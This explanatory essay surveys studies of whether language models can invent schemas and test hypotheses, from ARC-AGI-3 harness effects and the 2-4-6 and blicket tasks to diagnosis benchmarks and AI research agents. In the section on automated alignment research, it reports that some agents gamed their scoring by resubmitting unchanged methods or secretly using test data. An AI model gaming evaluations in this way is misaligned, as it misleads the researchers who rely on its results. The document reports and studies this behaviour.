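ARC Prize uses "harness" to mean the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning between turns. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit in the model's limited working space.

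Keeping the reasoning raised Astra's score substantially. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the second score is 34 points above Astra's best Standard result. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction let Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. The Decoder reported that Sol scored 38.3% overall with those settings, but OpenAI had measured this on the easier public games.

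The figure to compare with earlier ones for progress over time is 62.7%. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combined the effects of a better model and a more generous harness. It is less clear which figure to use for a comparison with people. People in the San Francisco tests could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, but a model can't do that in the Standard harness. However, ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should manage with its own notes. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

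In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model was the first to reach 100%. That is barely higher than 99.9%, and it can be compared with the September results only if the harness was the same. The report also mentions users' complaints about the model, so a perfect score on these games doesn't guarantee good work elsewhere.

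### Did the models invent anything?

A high score might come from training on similar games, and the model would then again be choosing a familiar schema. The private games and the rule against shared mechanics make this less likely but can't exclude it, since outsiders don't know what OpenAI used in training. Astra's notes from the games are more direct evidence.

ARC Prize found that Astra had devised a shorthand for the state of the board in a game with extendable arms. Astra recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the length of each arm, and wrote its plan in the same notation: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 8 and the 10 refer to colours. In another game it noted the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. These notes are schemas in the ordinary sense of the word, because they have a place for each property that matters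 in the game and leave out thousands of irrelevant cells.

Astra also revised its schemas. ARC Prize ran it in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game it built a program to find its way around. When it met guards it added rules for combat, and later a model of moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The Xerox team similarly revised its schema when a description of printers had no place for parts within parts. The human players had no computer to program, so the PRO-LONG runs aren't a fair comparison. But on the Provider Adapter harness, without those tools, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

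Astra's weights stayed fixed throughout, so a model can accommodate something new without fine-tuning, by keeping a schema in its notes and retained reasoning for as long as the task lasts. The model may retain none of it afterwards, whereas a person who learns a game can usually still play it the next day.

The results also cast doubt on what the low scores in March meant. A person sees a picture, while a model may receive 4,096 numbers and have to work out that some of them form a wall. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of discovery in games, includes a small experiment on this, with five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026)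 also attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning.

The ARC Prize Foundation had drawn the opposite conclusion. Its launch paper described a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. The Foundation reasoned that if the model could win with the right strategy, it must be able to read the grid. But the harness also let the model use Python code to extract information from earlier frames, which could make up for trouble reading the grid as well as for poor strategy. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The text versions don't settle the matter either, because five is a small sample and the public games are the easier ones. Still, it seems likely that trouble reading the grid caused part of the gap in March, and that the models were already better at finding rules than their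 scores suggested.

### Learning the rules or predicting the outcome

Winning a game suggests that a player has understood it, but some programs make progress without much understanding. In a 2025 preview competition, the best entry was a neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those first. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. Players score higher if they use fewer actions, which is meant to limit how well such searches do. Astra's efficiency is hard to explain as lucky exploration, but the benchmark only checks whether the player wins.

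AutumnBench, from Warrier and colleagues' *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), tests knowledge of the rules more directly. A player first explores a small grid world without a goal, then has to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, plan a route to a goal, or notice that one of the world's rules has changed. A player who had only memorised a winning series of moves would fail. The 517 people tested did better than three leading models of 2025. Those models came before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the result may not hold for Astra.

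A model can also predict accurately without having learned the underlying rule, so accurate predictions are weak evidence of a good schema. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the kind used in language models on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' paths well. But when they adapted it to predict the forces that produce those paths, its answers didn't obey Newton's law of gravitation and implied different laws for different samples of data. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only for orbits. It was small and specialised, so a large model trained on many physics texts might not fail in the same way.

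The same problem arises in the outbreak. A program that learned from Sunday's admissions that wedding guests were falling ill could correctly predict that Monday's patients would include more of them, without representing the salad leaves. But its predictions would go wrong when the wholesaler delivered the same leaves to a school, and the officer needs her schema for that kind of case.

### From games to messy documents

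ARC Prize warns against reading too much into Astra's result. The games are deterministic and narrow in scope, with fixed goals. An analyst's documents differ from the games in several ways that matter for building a schema.

The first is feedback. A player who misunderstands a rule can try it again on the next turn, and completing a level shows that the player has understood enough. The officer can't test an explanation by serving the wedding dinner again with a different salad. The Foundation argued in its launch paper that current models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and an exact check on correctness. ARC-AGI-3 supplies only the simplest background knowledge but a fairly clear check. With a pile of reports, a model usually has plenty of background knowledge, for example about food poisoning, but no clear check on whether it has chosen the right columns.

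Documents can also be false or irrelevant, and a source, such as a chef with a reputation to protect, may have a motive to mislead. Everything on an ARC-AGI-3 screen is true, but an analyst has to decide how far to trust a report before deciding where it belongs. The older models that Yousuf and colleagues tested missed the hidden plot in a set of reports of this kind.

Abandoning a plausible schema may also be harder than inventing one where none exists, particularly for models that tend to fit new information to what they have already learned. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately avoided games that resemble others, so a player usually has no tempting schema to give up, whereas the pink chicken gave the officer one from the start. Astra's additions to its maze program show that it can extend a schema, but they are weaker evidence that it would discard one.

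Finally, a game has one set of rules, but documents can support many reasonable schemas, which makes an invented schema hard to score. A historian might sort the same letters by author, by year or by what they reveal about the price of grain, depending on the question. One test is whether other people can apply the schema consistently. The Xerox team's third schema failed this test. Another, used in the literary research that Bamman and colleagues survey, is to train a classifier on a category and take its accuracy as a sign that the category is coherent. If an officer sorted her reports by length, her schema would pass both tests, so a schema should also be tested on whether it helps someone answer the question.

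Current models can therefore invent schemas in small worlds with consistent rules, and they need fewer trials than successful members of the public. For documents, Bamman and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and compared them with classifiers, so their results can't show whether people are better. A fairer test would give a current model and trained analysts the same reports, chosen so that the obvious schema fits most of them but is wrong. Scorers would then look at how the model and the analysts handled the five patients who had no row in the table.

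## Can language models test hypotheses in controlled experiments?

The officer added the salad leaves to her list of explanations when she rebuilt her table, but she still had to find out whether they were the cause. The investigation took four skills: proposing explanations, choosing a test that could tell them apart (asking every guest about the salad), updating her confidence when the answers came in, and deciding when she knew enough to stop and write her report. Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another. GPT-4's ten hypotheses about the terrorist plot, for example, were evidence only of its ability to propose explanations. Psychologists designed several small, artificial tasks to study these skills in people, and researchers have recently given the same tasks to language models.

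Bayes' rule shows what makes a test useful, particularly in its odds form:

Pr(H₁ | E) / Pr(H₂ | E) = Pr(H₁) / Pr(H₂) × Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂)

The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For example, the care-home cases were twelve times as probable if the leaves caused the outbreak as if the chicken did, so they raised the odds of leaves over chicken from 1:4 to 3:1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds.

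### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and hear whether each fitted, until they announced the right rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

Suppose someone is deciding between two rules, "rises by two" and "any rising sequence", and asks the experimenter whether 8-10-12 fits. Both rules predict a yes, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a yes doesn't favour either rule. Testing 1-2-3 can distinguish them, because only "any rising sequence" predicts a yes. If the experimenter never makes mistakes, one answer is enough to choose between the two rules. If he answers wrongly 5% of the time, a yes to 1-2-3 is 19 times as probable under "any rising sequence" as under "rises by two". Someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of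 "rises by two" should then favour the other rule by about 2 to 1. After any number of triples like 8-10-12, the odds would still be 9 to 1, though each yes might feel like support.

Confirmation bias here means preferring tests that should agree with one's current guess when other tests would reveal more. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Failing to Falsify* that only six of Wason's 29 participants were right at their first announcement, although 21 eventually found the rule. For every triple that fitted their current guess, those six proposed 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with only 0.24 among participants whose first announcement was wrong.

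Testing a triple that fits the guess isn't always a mistake, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. It depends on how the guess differs from the truth. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, work through the possible relations, three of which apply to wrong guesses about Wason's rule:

| Wrong guess | Compared with the true rule | Triple that would refute it |
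|---|---|---|
| "Rises by two" | Too narrow | 1-2-3, outside the guess (answer: yes) |
| "Three different numbers" | Too broad | 6-4-2, inside the guess (answer: no) |
| "Three even numbers" | Partly overlapping | Either of these |

Wason's opening example tends to prompt guesses that are too narrow, which makes the habit of testing examples that fit the guess unusually harmful. That habit would be the right strategy if the guess were too broad.

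### Models on versions of the task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a similar game to eleven models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In each of 80 games, a model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most rules, 73%, and the weakest model found 6%. The top score isn't evidence that models match people, even though 72% of Wason's participants eventually found his rule, because the two studies used different rules. A model also counted as successful if any of its many guesses was right, so it never had to decide when to stop.

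Models that more often tested triples that didn't fit their guesses also tended to find more rules. But Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found 41% of the rules with step-by-step reasoning and 33% without it, even though reasoning made its tests more confirmatory. The ratio of triples that contradicted its guesses to triples that fit them fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses or by helping the model learn more from each answer.

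The researchers also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to reverse a property of the last triple, for example by following a rising triple with a falling one. The second was to find two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. The instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reasoned before answering, but had mixed results among the others. The improvement suggests that some of the models' confirmation bias is a default that instructions can change rather than a limit on their ability.

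Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers in the puzzle with words, since models have very likely read about the original. A game might open with three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals". A player who guesses "vertebrates" can't discover the mistake by naming three more vertebrates, but could by naming three insects. Of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests were examples that fit its current guess. For models without reasoning training, between 66% and 82% of tests fit the current guess, and none of these models found more than 41% of the rules. But the researchers designed the games so that early guesses would be too narrow, so a model that always tested outside its guess would look unbiased here and still do badly on rules that are narrower than they first appear.

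Models in the same benchmark also failed to propose good hypotheses. OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B refuted wrong guesses with 59% of its tests, the highest rate of any model, compared with 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat, but it found fewer rules. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat had at some point guessed a rule about the words' spelling, such as that each contained exactly three vowels. Even a good test of a spelling rule does little to reveal a rule about meaning, such as "animals". Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only models, so we don't know how people would have done.

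### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have their own remedy for confirmation bias. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed, the analyst draws a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She fills it in row by row and tries to disprove explanations, looking for the one with the least evidence against it. Part of the officer's matrix might look like this:

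| Evidence | Chicken | Waiter | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of eleven hospital patients attended the dinner | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Two vegetarian guests fell ill | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Three care-home residents fell ill | Against | Against | Fits |
| One guest fell ill without eating salad | Unclear | Fits | Against |

The matrix shows that the top row, though it was the most striking fact on Wednesday morning, is useless for choosing between the explanations because its likelihood ratios are all close to 1. But the method is cruder than Bayes' rule. If the officer only counts the entries against each explanation, the waiter and the leaves tie at one each, even though the entry against the waiter is stronger. One guest might have caught something elsewhere or forgotten a mouthful of salad, but it is very hard to explain how a waiter could have infected three residents who never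 left their building.

The evidence that the method helps people is modest. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reviews several evaluations. In a study by the research organisation MITRE, everyone showed some confirmation bias, but people who used the matrix distorted the evidence less. Novices benefited more than experts. In another study, analysts found the method easy to learn and were confident that it would make their work more thorough, though this was their opinion and not a measure of their performance. Pirolli's group found that people considered no more evidence or hypotheses with a computer version than with a paper one.

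The group then built a tool for sharing matrices. Teams whose members started with different biases showed less confirmation bias than teams whose members all started with the same bias. The mixed teams did no better than people working alone, and Pirolli suspected that the effort of collaborating had cancelled out its benefits.

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used this method with current language models. The closest evidence comes from the instruction to consider opposites, which also makes the player look beyond a favourite explanation. A model could fill in a large matrix very quickly, so it might gain more from the method than people do. But it would also have to judge each entry correctly, and a matrix filled with confident mistakes could be worse than no matrix.

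### The blicket detector

The best direct comparison between people and models uses a machine that lights up when certain objects, which developmental psychologists call "blickets", are placed on it. Under an "or" rule, any blicket sets off the machine, while under an "and" rule, all of them must be on it. In earlier experiments, adults often assumed an "or" rule and did worse than young children when the rule was "and". Language models may have picked up the same preference, since *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which agents reliably inferred "or" rules but failed on "and" rules.

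In those earlier experiments with adults, the experimenter chose the evidence. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let people choose it themselves. They recruited 306 adults online and renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make the task less familiar. One group of 102 could put any combination of four objects on the machine, test it as often as they liked, and stop when they were ready to name the nexioms and the rule. Six language models did the same, through text. Each object may or may not be a nexiom and there are two rules, which gives 2⁴ × 2 = 32 hypotheses at the start. The researchers measured what each test contributed as:

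Information gain = log₂(hypotheses left before the test / hypotheses left after it)

A test that halves the list of remaining hypotheses gives the player one bit of information, while a test like 8-10-12 gives none, because every remaining hypothesis predicts the same result. "And" rules take longer to establish. If object A lights the machine alone, A is a nexiom. If A and B light it together, the player has to test further, because either object might be enough or the machine might need both.

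The table gives the share of attempts that identified both the right objects and the right rule:

| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5, a model from August 2025, therefore did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remain behind the "top human" participants on "and" rules, but no model could have beaten this group because it includes only people with perfect scores. When GPT-5 solved an "and" rule, it used slightly fewer tests than adults did, averaging 10.4 against their 11.2. The top participants averaged 8.5.

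GPT-5's lead comes with caveats. Its 24 attempts per rule were four runs on each of six arrangements of objects, with the randomness setting at zero, so they are weaker evidence than 24 different people would be. The participants were members of the public, and working scientists might have done better. The other five models, most released in the same year, did worse than people on "and" rules, in some cases far worse.

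Choosing a test was evidently little use to adults who didn't see its result. Of two further groups, one watched another person's tests, and the other proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under "and" rules, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests without seeing the results. Thinking of one test and seeing the result of another may have confused the last group.

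### Learning like people and learning as well as people

Psychologists also study how learners propose and update hypotheses when they don't choose the evidence themselves. In one task, people see sets of shapes and have to work out which are "wudsy", a made-up word whose hidden meaning might be "blue or small, but not both". They label the shapes in each set and then learn the correct answers. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a written version of this task with 112 rules and compared the models with people from a 2016 experiment.

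Towards the end of each list, people labelled 83.5% of the shapes correctly. Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, got 84.0% right and GPT-4 got 81.3%. GPT-4 was better than people on rules about an object's own features (98.7% against 93.2%) but worse on rules about the object's relation to others in the set (73.7% against 79.2%).

Loo and colleagues then asked whether a model could also learn the way people do. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B on the share of people who had called each shape wudsy, and tested it on lists it hadn't seen. The tuned model's probabilities explained 84.8% of the variance (the squared correlation) in the share of people who answered yes. The model fitted people's responses better than the best earlier models, which apply Bayes' rule to a built-in set of logical concepts. The fit was about as good on 20 rules left out of the tuning, though these shared parts with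 the rules used in tuning. Tuning brought hardly any improvement on a rule about the majority colour, an idea absent from the tuning data.

A model can fit people's answers well without being as able as people, because reproducing their mistakes improves the fit. If 40% of people wrongly call a small green circle wudsy, a model that gives it a 40% chance of being wudsy fits them perfectly, while one that correctly gives it no chance fits them worse. In the experiment, when Loo and colleagues tuned Gemma-7B on the correct answers instead, its accuracy rose to 92.7% but it explained only 57.6% of the variance. The version that resembled people was also poor at some rules that people learned well, such as "same colour as another object".

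It is uncertain how closely the processes behind the models' answers resemble human reasoning. The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* quotes Jake Russin, a researcher outside the study, who warned that a model trained to predict human language may simply have learned to imitate people. GPT-4's descriptions of its rules matched the true rule for 44% of the simpler rules and none of the relational ones, which suggests that it can give correct labels without understanding the rule. People's descriptions were too vague to score, so people might not have done any better.

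In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposes possible rules in ordinary words, and a separate program uses Bayes' rule to weigh them. With 100 proposals per batch, this combination explained 81% of the variance in people's responses, far more than GPT-4 did alone. This suggests that GPT-4-era models could propose sensible rules but were less good at weighing them.

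### Updating as clues arrive

Two studies from 2026 reached different results on how well newer models revise their guesses as evidence arrives. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, used Concept, a board game in which players guess a word from another player's clues. People succeed more than 90% of the time, while no model exceeded 40%. Models had trouble correcting their first guesses as more clues came in. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, adapted a detective game in which players receive evidence in stages and answer open questions about the case. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. Models that reason before answering had an advantage at the early stages, when there was little evidence. Models did less well on longer cases, and even the longest were only about 4,000 words.

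The clues probably explain the difference. A detective story describes its evidence in prose, which models handle best. A clue in Concept makes sense only to someone who can work out why the other player chose it, and Gevers and Daelemans found that models also struggled with this. An analyst needs both abilities, because a source may be trying to inform or mislead her.

She also has to ignore things that aren't evidence. A client is about as likely to hope the chicken is to blame whether or not it is, so the likelihood ratio of that hope is close to 1. By that standard, the models in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that shifted their conclusions under pressure did so without evidence.

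### Knowing when to stop

Most of these experiments set a fixed number of turns or let the player guess freely, so they reveal little about stopping. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, made it part of the score. Fifteen models played a version of Eleusis, a card game in which a secret rule, such as "only red cards", determines which cards a player may lay down. On each turn the model played a card, stated its best guess and its confidence, and decided whether to commit. Waiting a turn cost one point and a wrong guess cost two. If *p* is the chance that the guess is right, committing now is worthwhile when:

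p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2, or p > 2/3

Following this rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate, and it usually wasn't. When models stated 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Committing gains 0.4 points on average when the chance of being right is 80%, but loses 1.4 when it is 20%. The measure may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model that keeps the same wrong rule for ten turns is counted wrong ten times, whereas a correct commitment ends the round. Most models partly made up for their overconfidence by waiting until they reported 80% or 90% confidence before committing.

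GPT-5.2 Pro had the opposite fault of waiting too long. Its confidence was close to accurate and it hardly ever committed to a wrong rule, but it waited 4.6 turns on average after finding the right one. Hugging Face, the company where Louapre works, calculated that the model would have gained six or more points per round if guesses had carried no penalty, and its caution accounted for most of that difference. Whether such caution is a fault outside the game depends on the stakes. The officer might be right to wait a day before naming a wholesaler, but not if the same leaves are still on sale.

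Louapre's benchmark has no human scores, but the blicket experiment suggests that people often stop testing too early. Adults who faced an "and" rule ran 9.6 tests on average. Those who solved it averaged 11.2, so those who failed must have averaged only about six. Some may have been sure of a wrong answer, and others may have just wanted to finish an online task. Part of GPT-5's lead over these adults could therefore come from testing for longer rather than reasoning better.

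## Can language models test hypotheses in research and medicine?

In the experiments with number triples and blickets, researchers had fixed the rule in advance and each test gave a clear result. Doctors and scientists have a harder job. A doctor has to decide whether a test is worth its cost, and a scientist can't be sure that a question has a good answer. Diagnosis is easier to study than scientific research because medical journals have published many difficult cases with their solutions.

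### Difficult diagnoses

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test that Microsoft researchers built from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or a program asks questions and orders medical tests until ready to name the disease. A separate language model holds the full case and reveals only the information requested. The test therefore covers everything the public-health officer had to do, including deciding when to stop.

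Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold that gives one model several roles, including keeping a ranked list of possible diseases, choosing tests, and looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly. The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged about 20% and spent more on tests. The scaffold raised the accuracy of models from several companies by 11 percentage points on average, so most of the lead over the doctors probably came from the models themselves.

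The doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines, reference works or language models. In a clinic, they would look up an unfamiliar condition or send the patient to a specialist. The system therefore beat unaided generalists, a lower standard than the care a good hospital provides.

The journal also chooses unusual cases, which changes what counts as good reasoning. Suppose a patient's symptoms are 100 times as probable under a rare disease as under a common one, but the common disease is 1,000 times as frequent. By Bayes' rule, the common disease is still ten times as likely. A doctor who considers common diseases first will do well in a clinic but badly on the journal's cases, while a program that favors rare diagnoses for every patient might do the reverse.

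Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with hundreds of doctors. On cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors who could use conventional reference sources and 41% for doctors who could also use GPT-4. These doctors had their usual tools, so missing tools can't explain a gap of that size. But the model showed no clear improvement over GPT-4 at estimating how probable a disease was before and after a test result.

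The researchers also gave the model the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department, and it did better than the doctors who gave second opinions on the same records. But nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask those patients and what to write down, so the comparison measured how well the model interpreted evidence, not how well it chose which evidence to collect. Microsoft's test did measure that choice, though on less typical patients. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 could match or beat many practising doctors at diagnosis from written information.

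### Two unpublished research questions

Someone who has just spent months on a research question can judge an agent's attempt at it, even without a known answer to check against. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the original authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

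The first question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a further allowance for experiments. The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the second 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

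The agents handled the engineering well enough. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but they didn't. The researchers did have to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a rewrite because the prose was hard to follow.

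Both sets of authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested these hypotheses. The agents used small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially, and they dropped a hypothesis when the effect failed to appear.

A small calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right, and that the experiment is so small that it would detect a real effect only 20% of the time. If there is no effect, the experiment will report one by accident 5% of the time. When it finds nothing, the hypothesis should still have this probability:

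Pr(right | nothing found) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

The agent has learned almost nothing. If the experiment had been large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same disappointing result would have lowered the probability to about 10%.

The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Its reviewers complained that it had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied, that one of its measures might be circular and that its training dataset was small and poorly justified. They also found the paper so dense and hedged that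 they struggled to work out what the agent had done.

This is nearly the opposite of the confirmation bias that many models showed in the 2-4-6 games. The agents gave up their best ideas too easily, then stuck to the conclusion that nothing worked. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents misrepresented their results to make them look better, although seven of eleven collaborators had expected them to cherry-pick.

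The agents could also have known that their evidence was weak, because each could send its draft to a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that a better one was impossible. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

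So the model could recognise weak evidence when reviewing a paper, but didn't use that ability when writing one. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

They repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. This run improved on the earlier one by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were also too small and it contributed nothing new. It had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days.

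The test covered only two questions, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers and had their own solutions in mind. Some of the team disclose that they are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely. The agents had to submit a paper, even if they found nothing worth publishing. They were also held to a demanding standard, the work of specialists who had spent months on it, and nobody gave a person the same question and six days. These limits don't make the papers good, but they leave open how many human researchers would have done better under the same conditions. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

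### Research with a score for every attempt

The same model did much better in a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with whatever the user believes.

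Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read what others had tried, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome on three to five safety tests. For each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

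Share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies together the share of the gap closed on each test and takes the root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53% but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on one test and neglecting the others. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

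The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents overtook the people after 6.4 hours. Other agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

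Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. Adults in the blicket experiment also did badly when they couldn't see the results of their own tests. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per behaviour. Even if all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven behaviours, because no human idea improved every safety test while preserving the model's general abilities.

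The more useful comparison may be with the two rejected papers, because the model was the same:

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question | Improve a small model's scores on named tests |
| Feedback | Comments from AI reviewers | A score for every attempt |
| After each attempt | The agent decided whether to start afresh | A new session began automatically |
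| People's part | Set the question and graded the paper | Chose the behaviours, tests and rules |
| Outcome | Two rejections | Improvement on all ten behaviours |

The agents in the second study didn't have to do two things that the agents in the first did badly. They didn't have to judge whether their evidence was strong enough, because they could see from the score whether a method had worked. They also didn't have to notice that they were stuck, because each agent began every attempt in a new session with notes on what it and the others had tried. This plausibly explains why the studies' results differed, but it isn't proven, because the studies also differ in other ways, including subject and scaffold.

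People had also done much of the hypothesis testing in advance by choosing good tests. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single safety test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. People had to know that deception needs several different measures, and which ones to use. The agents also sometimes tried to cheat, and the researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for this. Some agents, for instance, resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, or secretly used data from the tests.

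Much research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when tasks are hard for people to check, the work could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The faults in the rejected papers were obvious to experts, which is reassuring, but if a model wrote better and reasoned the same way, its faults might be harder to catch.

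### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had given agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to search genetic databases for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent then found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of them. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

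The agents also began to test the idea, using data from a 2022 experiment on infected microbes. They reported that the microbes made large amounts of RNA from the repeats. This makes the pattern less likely to be an accident, but it doesn't show what the system is for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who wasn't involved, told CNN that the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. No peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

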